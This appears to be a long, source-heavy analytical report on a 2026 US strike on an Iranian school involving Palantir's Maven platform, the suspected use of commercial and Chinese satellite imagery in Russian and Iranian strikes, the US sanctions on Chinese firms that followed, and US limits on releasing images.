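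President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In July he accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake was "possible", but doubted that anyone could ever write a conclusive report. The Centcom commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the campaign for Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. By contrast, it took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

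Officials involved in the unpublished review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI were to blame, according to Erfan (2026). Of these causes, Erfan's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI.

### How long a proper check takes

The following illustration estimates how much time reviewers have at 1,000 targets a day. The staffing is invented, because the number of people who reviewed the Iranian targets is not public.

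If 20 people, the size of the Army's cell in the exercises, each spent a 12-hour shift only checking targets, they would have a total of 240 hours to check 1,000 targets, or 14.4 minutes per target. If two people had to check each target independently, each would have about seven minutes. With 2,000 people, there would be 24 hours of work per target. The real number of reviewers was probably well above 20, since the DIA and NGA have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at each regional command.

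In 14 minutes, a reviewer can open a recent image and confirm that a building is still there. Finding out what it is now used for takes longer, because the reviewer has to compare images from several years, search maps and websites, and ask the responsible agency about anything that doesn't fit. If that takes two hours per target, 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours of work, which is a 12-hour day for 167 people.

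But a building can be checked before the day of the strike. The same 20 people could have done all 2,000 hours in a little over eight days before the war began, and the United States had a say in when it began. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists beforehand. A further check on the fixed sites would have taken time of the same order.

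Reviewers could also have started with the oldest records. If 300 of the 1,000 relied on images more than five years old, checking those would take 600 hours, or two and a half days for 20 people. The building had been a school for about ten years, so the pace of the first day is a poor excuse for the mistake, though it may explain one about a moving launcher.

### Did the software cause the error?

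Some evidence suggests that the software contributed to the mistake. The Washington Post's sources said that during planning Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked targets by importance. Officials involved in the Pentagon review named overreliance on AI as one of the causes. A ten-year-old label can look as reliable as a new one on a modern screen, and Just Security warns that a tool fed with old DIA codes may have "laundered" the mistake.

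Other officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources say the AI tools mostly help with unknown or moving targets. They say the Minab base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance for a list that the United States had built up over decades, which would mean the building was on the list before Maven existed.

The error depended on an old database entry that wrongly listed a naval building at the site. If the entry had been correct, planners would have had no naval building there to hit. There is no sign that Palantir's software created the entry, which would have been in the database without it. The Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999 had a similar cause, because military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

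The software may still have made the strike more likely by increasing the number of targets. If older methods allowed about 100 strikes on the first day, planners might have left the building off a shorter list or had time to look at it properly. They might also have hit it anyway, because the Guard's navy was a priority. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

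"Human error" is also a loose description, because it covers decisions by very different people. The analyst correctly recorded the change in 2019, but other officials left the tool the analyst used unconnected to the database. Managers let the replacement system fall behind, and Hegseth cut the staff who dealt with protected sites. If CNN's sources are correct, senior commanders then accepted a known risk to save time. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession and that he could barely find people for it in 2017. On the evidence so far, people's decisions caused the strike, and the software let them make more of those decisions in a day.

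The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside the platform, is less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest, and Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. None of the three connects Claude to the Minab record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

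Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to the Washington Post in March. Palantir has since said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir's statement fits the public reports about where the wrong label came from, but it leaves open whether the platform showed the age of the record. Outsiders can't check the statement while the Pentagon withholds the investigation.

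By November Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its business pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Software that compares images and reads public maps could well protect civilians, and such a search would probably have found the school. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of early military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose when the tools came in, and found no evidence that they reduced it. This doesn't prove that the software caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes also affect civilian harm.

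### Putting dates and confidence on data

Checking the customer's identity would not have prevented the strike on the school. Palantir's customer, the US government, was also the end user, and it used the software for its intended purpose. Anthropic's contract limits would not have prevented the strike either, because they did not cover strikes that people approve.

Dating each entry might have helped. Satellite companies record when they take each picture, but that date can be lost when an analyst turns the picture into an entry such as "naval facility". The entry should show the date of its newest source image and the date when someone last used an image to judge what the building was for. The date of the last edit is no substitute, because correcting a coordinate can make a ten-year-old judgement look new.

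The age of a target list matters even if buildings rarely change use. Suppose one military building in a thousand becomes civilian each year. After ten years, about 10 entries in a list of 1,000 would be wrong. If one in a hundred changed each year, about 96 would be wrong. The list doesn't show which ones, so a planner who strikes all 1,000 without checking should expect to hit some civilian buildings.

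Confidence scores need more care, because a detector can give a two-storey building a high score without any information about who is inside. A supplier that put "90 per cent" beside "naval facility" would encourage people to trust a judgement it had no means of making. A notice stating that military use was last confirmed in 2013, and that a new wall and entrances were visible in 2016, would be more useful. Image companies could produce such notices from their archives, and a new entrance is a good reason for a person to look again.

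Image suppliers can date only the images they sell. Palantir is better placed because its platform shows the image, the target record and the strike options together. But dates and alerts work only if someone acts on them, and the warnings CNN described apparently did not stop anyone. If half the entries on a list are flagged, busy officers will learn to ignore the flags. A stronger design would block approval of a strike on a fixed building until a named person had attached a recent image or explained in writing why the strike should go ahead without one. Moving targets would need an exception, since a launcher may fire or drive off while an officer fills in the form. The military would have to agree to this block and could ask Palantir to remove it.

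Since the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes, The Yeshiva World reports. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom has also tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. But Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases. An analyst who spots a school in Maven must get someone to change the source record as well, or the next planner who uses that record can be given the old label.

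## Satellite images bought before strikes on Ukraine and on US bases

The planners who put the Minab school on a target list worked from an old record that a newer satellite image would have corrected. Anyone with a credit card can buy such images, including people planning an attack. Ukrainian officers suspect that Russia has used images from American companies to aim missiles, and US intelligence believes that Iran used images from a Chinese firm against American bases in 2026. In both wars, the suspicion arose because missiles hit places soon after satellites had photographed them.

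### How satellite images are sold

The cheapest satellite images to buy are those a company has already taken. The buyer outlines an area on a web map, picks a date from the archive, pays and downloads the file. The company learns whose card was used and which area and date the buyer chose. These details are weak evidence of intent, because surveyors, journalists and property lawyers buy the same files. But an archive image may be all an attacker needs to target a fixed site such as a factory.

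Ordering a new image, known in the trade as tasking, costs more. The buyer gives coordinates, a range of dates and the sharpness required, and the operator points a satellite at the spot on one of its passes. One US company quoted $1,200 for a new image of an apartment in Odesa, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian insider suggests Russia’s precision strikes rely on US satellite imagery*, an account of a 2024 article in The Atlantic. The company learns from the order that someone wants to see this place now. It could learn more from a second order for the same place the day after an explosion there, if anyone compared orders with the news.

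Subscribers pay for months of access to an image library, or for regular images of areas they choose. The company can log which areas they view and download images of. It can learn more about a subscriber from these logs than from the contract, because a grain trader and an air force could sign identical contracts.

When a reseller sells an image, the producer may not see the buyer's name, and the reseller can't see what the same person bought elsewhere. Kyiv Post recounts that The Atlantic's reporter tested a reseller of Planet Labs images. He gave a name and credit card details and received a high-resolution picture of Zaporizhzhia, a front-line city, a few minutes later.

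Outsiders can see part of this market, because sellers let people search their archives by date and coordinates. Tens of thousands of the listed images cover Ukraine, according to ITC.ua. A listing gives the place and time of an image but doesn't name the customer, and there may not have been one, since operators also take pictures on their own initiative to stock the archive.

### Image orders before Russian strikes

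In March 2024 The Atlantic published Graeme Wood's *A Suspicious Pattern Alarming The Ukrainian Military*. A Ukrainian military source told him that a satellite would photograph a site, a missile would arrive days or weeks later, and sometimes another satellite would then take more images, perhaps to check the damage. The source thought this had happened too often "to be random".

The clearest example is an isolated airfield near Myrhorod, in central Ukraine, which Russian missiles struck on 2 April 2022. In the week before the attack, customers asked American companies for pictures of it at least nine times. Another request came a week after the attack, according to Kyiv Post. Someone also ordered images of a military factory in Lviv before a strike in March 2022, and of Kyiv shortly before a barrage of more than 40 missiles in January 2024. An executive at a firm that analyses satellite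 images, whom Wood did not name, matched orders with strikes and counted more than 350 probable cases in the first year of the war. The executive blamed resale, which few controls cover, more than direct sales.

Kateryna Chernohorenko, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, said her ministry's experts suspected Russia of buying satellite images through third-party companies. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said that Russia had used commercial images before and that all countries bought them, including Ukraine, according to Nordot.

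Maxar and Planet, the two American companies whose satellites had photographed the sites, told The Atlantic that they vetted customers and obeyed the US ban on dealing with Russia. Maxar had stopped doing business with Russian organisations in March 2022 and had tightened its controls on images of Ukraine. Planet had reviewed the orders that preceded strikes and found no evidence of misuse. Neither company would say whether it suspected Russia of using its satellites, or how it kept out Russian front companies.

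The Ukrainian investigators Molfar (2024) examined 321 Russian strikes between February and December 2022. They looked for satellite images taken within a week of each strike and reported that images had preceded 277 of the strikes, or 86 per cent. The sellers included American and Chinese companies. Eight of the images taken before the Lviv strikes of late March 2022, for instance, came from the Chinese companies Beijing Space View Tech and 21AT.

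Molfar's staff also approached three resellers, posing as buyers from Kazakhstan with a false company name and email address. They asked the first, Geo-Alliance, for recent images of Congo, because a request for Ukraine would have looked suspicious. Geo-Alliance said it could sell through foreign companies, but withdrew the next day and offered images from a Chinese satellite instead. The second, Geoproject, agreed to sell Maxar images. The third, Innoter, offered archive images from the WorldView-2 satellite, some dated November 2022, eight months after Maxar said it had stopped dealing with Russia.

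Molfar concluded that the American companies would not check a buyer with a false identity, but its test doesn't fully support this. Two resellers were willing to deal with a stranger, but Molfar described no completed purchase and no request for images of a Ukrainian military site, where a producer's extra controls should apply. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked eight satellite companies about the findings and got no replies, according to its *Satellite cos. sell images of Ukrainian locations later targeted by Russian missiles* (2024).

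### How often an image precedes a strike by chance

Molfar looked only at places that Russia struck. To judge the 86 per cent figure, one also needs to know how often satellites photographed similar places that Russia did not strike.

In this invented example, Ukraine has 1,000 sites that Russia might consider worth striking with a missile, such as airfields, depots, factories and power stations. In any week, satellites photograph 800 of them for newspapers, researchers, insurers, allied governments and Ukraine's own forces. Russia strikes 20 sites that week and has bought no images. If its choice of targets is unrelated to the images, about 16 of the 20 will have been photographed. An investigator working back from the strikes would find about 16 suspicious sequences of an image followed by a strike each week, and at the same rate would find about 257 among Molfar's 321 strikes.

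Molfar found images for 277 of the 321 sites. If satellites normally photographed 80 per cent of such sites in a week, chance would explain about 257. The extra 20 could mean that Russia bought some images, or only that the real coverage was 86 per cent. But if coverage was 20 per cent, chance would explain about 64, and an innocent explanation for 277 would be very hard to find. Without the real coverage figure, we can't tell whether the result is strong or weak evidence. It is probably weak near the front, where many people order images of everything. Molfar rightly drew attention to quieter regions, but gave no separate count for them.

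If Russia secretly bought images of 15 of its 20 targets while everyone else carried on as before, four of the other five would still have been photographed by chance. Even heavy Russian buying would therefore raise the share of struck sites with an image only from 80 to 95 per cent, or 19 of the 20.

An image order and a strike can also have the same cause. If Ukraine moves jets to an airfield, analysts will order pictures of it, and Russia may attack because a spy reported the jets. Pryvokzalne, a village of about 600 people in the Sumy region, is harder to explain that way. Someone bought a Maxar image of the area two days before Russia shelled it in October 2022, and Molfar found nothing of note there except a railway station. But this is a single case, which Molfar picked as an illustration after searching hundreds of strikes. Jack O'Connor, who teaches geospatial intelligence at Johns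 Hopkins University, reviewed a selection of Wood's cases and said the data suggested the Russians were doing what the Ukrainians suspected, but couldn't prove a causal link.

The companies could go further than O'Connor because they know which account placed each order. In the invented week, missiles hit 2 per cent of all sites, so an account would stand out if it ordered images of 15 places and missiles hit all of them. If those 15 orders came through a reseller that also placed 285 for ordinary customers, about 21 of its 300 orders would precede a strike. That is 7 per cent, enough for the producer to ask for the customers' names.

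A careful buyer would spread the orders across resellers. With three orders a week through each of five such resellers, each reseller would have about nine hits in 300 orders, compared with six expected by chance, which is too small a difference to reveal the buyer in one week's figures. After ten weeks, each reseller would have about 90 hits instead of 60, which is unlikely to be chance, but the strikes would already have happened. Planet's review was therefore the right kind of check, but its value depends on whether Planet could see who was buying through its resellers.

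### Tagged images of American bases

MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, published the satellite images that worried the Pentagon in 2026. It posted them free of charge on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Business listings give the Chinese government a 5.5 per cent stake in the company, which is small by Chinese standards, according to *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026), a report by Australia's ABC News. MizarVision also holds the certificate that suppliers to the Chinese military need.

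In the week before the war began on 28 February, MizarVision posted analysed images of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia at least half a dozen times. It marked the base's Patriot air-defence batteries on 24 February and dozens of aircraft on 27 February. Less than 48 hours after the 27 February post, Iran attacked the base and fatally wounded an American service member. MizarVision also followed two US carrier groups on their way to the region and listed the aircraft gathering at bases in Israel and Qatar. It occasionally showed Iranian equipment too, including a drone carrier.

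An object detector produces the tags. MizarVision's software counts aircraft, follows their movements and picks out hangars, fuel stores, missile batteries and radar sites, according to Duveiller (2026), in *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous*, a study for the French institute IFRI. A skilled analyst could find everything the tags show in the picture, but the tags save time and partly replace the skill. Prince Sultan, for example, hosts both tanker aircraft and E-3 radar planes, which are four-engined jets of similar size. The obvious difference from above is the E-3's radar disc, which is about nine metres across, or some 18 pixels in a half-metre image. A novice might overlook it on a crowded apron. Losing an E-3 hurts an air force more than losing a tanker, so the tag also helps an attacker decide what to hit first.

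Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) reports that tagging satellite images with AI cuts hours of work to minutes. That matters most for aircraft, which may leave within the day. Tagging doesn't make an image more recent, though, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that US forces "move things around" when adversaries share information about them. But an E-3 that Iran destroyed at Prince Sultan had repeatedly parked in the same place on an unprotected taxiway, according to a Washington Post investigation republished as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026).

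A Defense Intelligence Agency source told ABC that the Pentagon believed Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using MizarVision's images to choose targets, and a second US government source confirmed the classified assessment. The first source argued that Iran had attacked the specific equipment MizarVision identified, as well as the bases where it stood. Strikes on specific equipment are better evidence than strikes on bases that any planner would have listed. But Patriot batteries and radar planes are obvious targets for anyone fighting the United States, so the claim still needs a comparison with similar equipment that MizarVision had not tagged, and the source gave no figures.

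Other officials and analysts doubted that the tools were a real threat or that Iran relied on them, according to a second Washington Post report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. Some thought the firms were exaggerating. MizarVision claims to have tracked the US build-up before the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance", yet the operation surprised Beijing.

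Michael Dahm, an aerospace specialist at the Elliott School of International Affairs in Washington, found the free posts suspicious because "giving things away for free is a bad business model". He thought the Chinese state might be paying. A young company might simply want publicity. Several American firms became well known by releasing images of Russian troops around Ukraine in 2022. MizarVision did not respond to ABC or the Post.

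### Whose satellites took the pictures

MizarVision does not disclose where its images come from. The Post found that some appeared to come from Vantor and from Airbus, the European aerospace group. Chinese state media had earlier reported that the company used images from Planet. A person in China's private defence industry who knew the platform said it analysed publicly available Western images and had no real-time access to US satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, understood that the company bought many images from Jilin-1, a Chinese constellation run by Chang Guang Satellite Technology. At least some pictures were probably Chinese, because in March MizarVision celebrated the first Chinese satellite images of American F-22 fighters at an Israeli base.

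Of the two American denials, Planet's is the stronger. Vantor said that it sold no images to Chinese entities and that it limited orders over areas where US and allied forces were operating. This leaves open the possibility that a customer elsewhere resold an image to MizarVision. Planet said that MizarVision was not a client, and that Planet had checked the images posted during the war and found that none came from its satellites. If that check was sound, it rules out resale as well. Airbus did not answer the Post, but Duveiller reports that it later formally rejected the allegation and said it complied strictly with sanctions and export controls.

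Planet's kind of check is possible because an analyst can work out when and from what angle a picture was taken. Shadows give the approximate time of day, the lean of tall buildings gives the direction of the camera, and public orbital data show which satellites were overhead. The producer can then search its archive for the matching picture. If it finds one, its sales records will show who first bought it, but perhaps not who bought it later. Heavy cropping and compression make a picture harder to trace.

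China's foreign ministry said that the images came from "open-source channels" and that publishing them was routine market practice. Even if that is true, the original sellers might not have allowed this use, because images can become openly available when someone posts them in breach of a licence.

### A satellite sold in orbit

The Revolutionary Guard also seems to have acquired a satellite of its own. *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), carried in The Irish Times, is a Financial Times investigation from April 2026 based on leaked Iranian military documents. It reports that in September 2024 the Guard's Aerospace Force agreed to pay about 250 million renminbi ($36.6 million) for control of TEE-01B, a satellite launched from China that June. The seller, The Earth Eye, offers what it calls "in-orbit delivery", in which it launches and tests a satellite from China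 before handing it to a foreign customer. The satellite doesn't have to cross the customer's border, so customs officers in both countries never see it.

TEE-01B takes images at a resolution of about half a metre. The Guard's best earlier satellite, Noor-3, had a resolution of roughly 5 metres, at which a large aircraft is about nine pixels long. According to the documents, TEE-01B photographed Prince Sultan Air Base on 13, 14 and 15 March, around the time of an attack that damaged five US refuelling planes. It also photographed Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, sites near the US Fifth Fleet's base in Bahrain, and civilian sites such as a desalination plant in the United Arab Emirates.

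Iran could have bought about 30,000 images at the Odesa price for the same money. But sellers would have seen where Iran was looking, and any of them could have refused an order. With its own satellite, the Guard had to trust only the companies that kept it running.

The most important of those is Emposat, a Beijing company that operates ground stations in Asia, Latin America and elsewhere. A ground station sends commands to a satellite and collects its pictures. Under the agreement, Emposat supplied the software and the station network, so the Guard could run TEE-01B from anywhere. Iran's own stations are easy to bomb, as Israel and the United States had shown, but Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, said, "You can't just hit a Chinese ground station located in another country".

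It is uncertain what the two companies knew, and they probably knew different things. A brigadier general of the Aerospace Force signed the agreement, so if the documents are genuine and Earth Eye dealt with the Guard directly, it almost certainly knew its customer was military, although its website listed agriculture and emergency management as the satellite's purposes. Emposat might have seen only a technical account. A station operator knows which satellite it is serving and when, but encryption can hide the commands and the images from it.

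Neither company answered the Financial Times. A few days later Emposat denied knowing that Iran used its stations, and promised to follow Chinese export law. Beijing called the report untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports* (2026). The Financial Times had checked the documents against satellite images and orbital data, which supports the claim that TEE-01B was over those bases at those times, though orbital data cannot show who was directing the satellite.

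Iran also had other sources. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* describes Khayyam, a satellite with a resolution of about 0.7 metres that Russia built and launched for Iran in 2022. The Washington Post reported early in the war that Russia was giving Iran targeting information. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, accused Russia in July of supplying Iran with images of US bases, according to CBS News' *Zelenskyy accuses Russia of assisting Iran with satellite imagery of U.S. bases* (2026). A strike on a US base is therefore not enough to establish which country's satellite found the target, or whether a satellite found it.

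### The sanctions of 8 May 2026

On 8 May the US State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies under Executive Order 13949, a 2020 order against people who help Iran buy, make or use conventional arms. The sanctions freeze any assets the companies have under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to do business with them. The State Department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) makes a separate allegation against each company.

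The Earth Eye had "provided satellite imagery to Iran" during the war, which the department treated as a service or assistance connected with arms. The fact sheet does not mention the sale of TEE-01B. Chang Guang had photographed US and allied bases in response to Iranian requests. The department listed Chang Guang under another clause of the order, which covers activity that contributes, or risks contributing, to the spread of arms or of items for Iran's military. MizarVision had "published open-source images detailing U.S. military activity".

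The department did not accuse MizarVision of selling anything to Iran or taking requests from it, but listed the company under the same clause as Earth Eye. That clause requires a firm to have provided Iran with a service or assistance, so the listing treats publishing to everyone as helping Iran. By the same reasoning, a newspaper or research institute that annotated an image of a US base could be said to have helped Iran.

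There are arguments for treating MizarVision differently from a newspaper. It repeatedly posted images of the same base on the eve of a war, marked the weapons there, and advertised its ability to "expose" American forces. Fedasiuk suggested that open publication is also a convenient way to pass on intelligence while denying any link with the recipient. But the published allegation against MizarVision rests only on its publication of the images. The emergency-powers law behind such orders also bars the president from using it to restrict trade in informational materials, including photographs. MizarVision could raise that point in a US court, although a company with little business in America may not bother.

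Published satellite images let outsiders check official accounts of damage, a benefit the sanctions overlook. For most of the war the big American companies withheld images of the region at Washington's request, so the Post had to count the damage to US bases largely from pictures that Iranian media released. It found at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and items of equipment, far more than the government had acknowledged. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, saw "no random craters indicating misses" in the Iranian pictures. But Iran had chosen which pictures to release, so they would probably show few misses anyway.

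The United States had already sanctioned Chang Guang in December 2023, after accusing it of supplying images to Wagner, the Russian mercenary company. In April 2025 the State Department said that the company was supporting attacks on American interests by the Houthis, Yemen's Iran-backed rebels, and that Beijing was still supporting it after private US complaints, according to AFP's *US says China satellite company aiding attacks by Yemen's Huthis* (2025). If the later accusations are right, the first sanctions didn't stop Chang Guang from working for customers hostile to the United States. It can do without American customers if it has the provincial government backing and probable military support that Kasapoglu describes in *The War Above the War*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

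Beijing has consistently denied that the state was involved and said that Chinese companies must follow the law. It also has rules from 2021 for resisting foreign sanctions that apply inside China, and may encourage the firms to ignore the US sanctions. In the days after the sanctions were announced, Chang Guang and MizarVision kept communicating publicly as usual, according to China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*.

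### Whether the supply stopped

On 17 July, ten weeks after the sanctions, Iranian missiles hit the sleeping quarters at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. In September, US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained high-resolution images of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*. The officials would not name the companies and did not accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. Chinese officials had demanded proof when the Americans raised the matter.

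If the officials are right, the sanctions did not end the supply from China, though they may have stopped one firm and an unsanctioned company may have replaced it. The officials also said that Iran's aim had improved over the summer. Better images could explain this, but so could better guidance and practice.

In May the State Department said that satellite images enabled Iranian strikes on US forces, but in September a White House official said that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets. President Trump, who was preparing to receive Xi Jinping, told reporters that the Chinese "basically do what we do" (Sunil, 2026, *Chinese satellite intel linked to Iranian strikes that killed three American soldiers*). That remark would give a sanctioned company little reason to fear further action.

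Duveiller doubts that governments can control the flow of satellite images much longer. When one seller stops selling, a buyer can turn to another or go through an intermediary, and each country has its own rules. France, for example, vets the release of images through the prime minister's security secretariat, but that has no effect on a Chinese company. Duveiller expects only the sharpest images, from a few countries' military satellites, to remain under effective control. Kasapoglu would instead extend sanctions to the banks, insurers, brokers and cloud providers that image companies need.

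If the leaked agreement is genuine, the Guard already controls TEE-01B, and neither approach would let Earth Eye take it back. The satellite still needs a ground operator to send commands and receive images. According to the documents, that operator is Emposat, which the United States left off the May list. Emposat could refuse to serve that one satellite without having to know what any of its images showed.

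## Cutting off satellite images: Ukraine in 2025 and the Middle East in 2026

The United States can do little about Chinese firms that photograph its bases, but it has considerable influence over American satellite image companies. In March 2025 it cut off Ukraine's access to a government service that supplied commercial satellite images. In April 2026, during the Iran war, it asked American companies to stop releasing new images of the Middle East. Planet Labs, whose images had helped reporters investigate the Minab school strike, agreed to withhold them indefinitely.

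### How Washington can limit images

Since 1992, every US company that operates imaging satellites has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The licence lets the government order the company to withhold images for reasons of national security, a power known as shutter control. According to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Blind Spots* (2026), such an order is largely safe from press-freedom challenges because it binds a satellite company and not a publisher.

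The government has never formally used this power. Under its 2020 rules, it would have to apply any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary", and it acknowledged in those rules that foreign satellites can produce much of the same data.

Foreign competition has already loosened one older limit. According to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, Congress barred US companies from distributing images of Israel sharper than those on sale from foreign sources. NOAA first set the limit at 2 metres, then relaxed it to 0.4 metres after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already sold sharper images.

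The US government can also use its money to limit access to images. In October 2001, at the start of the Afghan war, it bought exclusive rights to every picture of Afghanistan from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. It could hardly do that now, with hundreds of imaging satellites in orbit, but its regular contracts still give it influence. Some operators earn as much as 59 per cent of their revenue from US defence and intelligence, according to *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

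Planet Labs reported in December 2025 that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, had renewed a $13.2 million contract until June 2026. The contract was due to expire within three months of the request to withhold images. No public evidence shows that officials tied the contract to the request, and they may not have needed to. Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer who uses satellite images to monitor wars, says pressure works "because the American government is their biggest customer" (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*).

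An informal request is the easiest of these methods to use because it needs no legal finding and isn't subject to the limits on area and duration in the 2020 rules. Three industry sources told Breaking Defense, for *Nowhere to hide* (2026), that officials had quietly urged companies, without ordering them, to limit public access to images of the Iran war.

### Ukraine's week without American images

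In early March 2025 President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. The pause also cut off Ukraine's free access to an online library of commercial satellite images that the US government had bought, many of them from Maxar.

The US government suspended the Ukrainian accounts without using shutter control. The satellites kept taking pictures of the front, and the companies could still sell them to other customers. The government did not need Maxar's consent because, as the buyer, it decided whom to share the images with.

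The gap lasted only a few days. On 11 March, at talks in Jeddah, the United States agreed to lift the wider intelligence pause. In the meantime, France said it would keep sharing its own intelligence, and Ukraine had been using a radar satellite from the Finnish company Iceye since 2022. Neither could readily replace an image library that Ukrainian officers could search themselves. The effect on the fighting is hard to judge over so short a period.

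CJR reports that Vantor, formerly Maxar, afterwards saw more interest from countries that wanted their own satellites and data streams. Ukraine did not object to limits in principle. In May 2024 it had announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to restrict images of its territory, because it feared that Russia was using them.

### Planet's hold, step by step

Planet operates more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day. In the first week of the Iran war, news organisations used commercial images to show a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack.

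On 6 March Planet began holding back new pictures of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours. The delay did not cover Iran, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Planet did not say whether the US authorities had asked for it. In a notice dated 9 March, Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and to allied bases nearby. It had consulted experts "inside and outside of government", but a spokesperson said that no government had required the change, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. This is compatible with what the industry sources told Breaking Defense, because officials could have quietly urged the change without requiring it.

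On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all image providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". Planet would release pictures of the region only case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. It expected the policy to last until the war ended, according to Ynetnews' *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* (2026).

The hold applied to pictures taken from 9 March onward. If Planet had been keeping to its two-week delay, it would by then have released everything taken up to about 21 March, so the new hold covered nearly two weeks of pictures that Iran, or anyone else, had already had a chance to buy. Customers still had any copies they had saved, but reporters who had not yet looked could no longer get the pictures.

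Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, told investors in June that critics had mischaracterised the policy. "All our core customers continue to have access in that area, straight away," he said (Alta Grove, *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue*, 2026). He said the company was trying to prevent publication that could endanger operations, and that it served media clients as needed. Marshall did not say who the core customers were, but defence and intelligence agencies account for most of Planet's business.

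### Vantor's limits

Vantor had fewer changes to make, because it had refused for years to give news organisations pictures of US and allied forces. During a war, it may also limit who can order new images or buy old ones of places where those forces operate or adversaries are attacking. It applied these controls to parts of the Middle East in March.

Vantor says it decides on such limits itself. It told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the request went to every provider. Vantor had at first promised not to delay the pictures of Iran and the region that it gives journalists for free, but by early April it was slowing their distribution in the Persian Gulf.

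### Whether the hold has ended

On 5 July the trade publication SatNews reported, in *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), that Planet had restored its supply of Middle East images. If so, the restoration was partial or brief. The United States resumed military operations against Iran that month, and later accounts describe limits still in force.

The restrictions loosened somewhat in the autumn. Apollo Mapping, which resells images from several producers, told customers on 6 October in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the no-go zones had shrunk significantly as tensions eased. Some of the zones had been in Europe and North America. Planet was also releasing individual images, including one of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

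But the limits still covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon in November, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), an account of Ballinger's video for the New York Times. On 2 December, *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) still described companies restricting access at Washington's request. Neither Planet nor the US government has announced an end date.

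### How long a delay protects troops

A short delay in releasing images makes military sense. An attacker can use a picture taken an hour after a drone strike to see whether the drone hit and what is left to aim at, and aircraft seen on an apron in the morning may still be there to attack that night.

The benefit of withholding an image shrinks as the image ages. If a tenth of the aircraft at a base move to a different place each day, about two-thirds will still be where the picture shows them after four days, fewer than a quarter after 14 days, and about 4 per cent after 30 days. Sam Lair, who researches weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR he thought that a two-week delay was enough to deal with targeting and that the reasoning for an indefinite hold was weak.

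Lair's argument is weaker for fixed sites and for aircraft that return to the same spot, such as the E-3 radar plane that Iran destroyed in Saudi Arabia. A longer hold could hide new buildings, repairs and parking habits, but not what was there before 9 March, because pictures of that were already in the archive.

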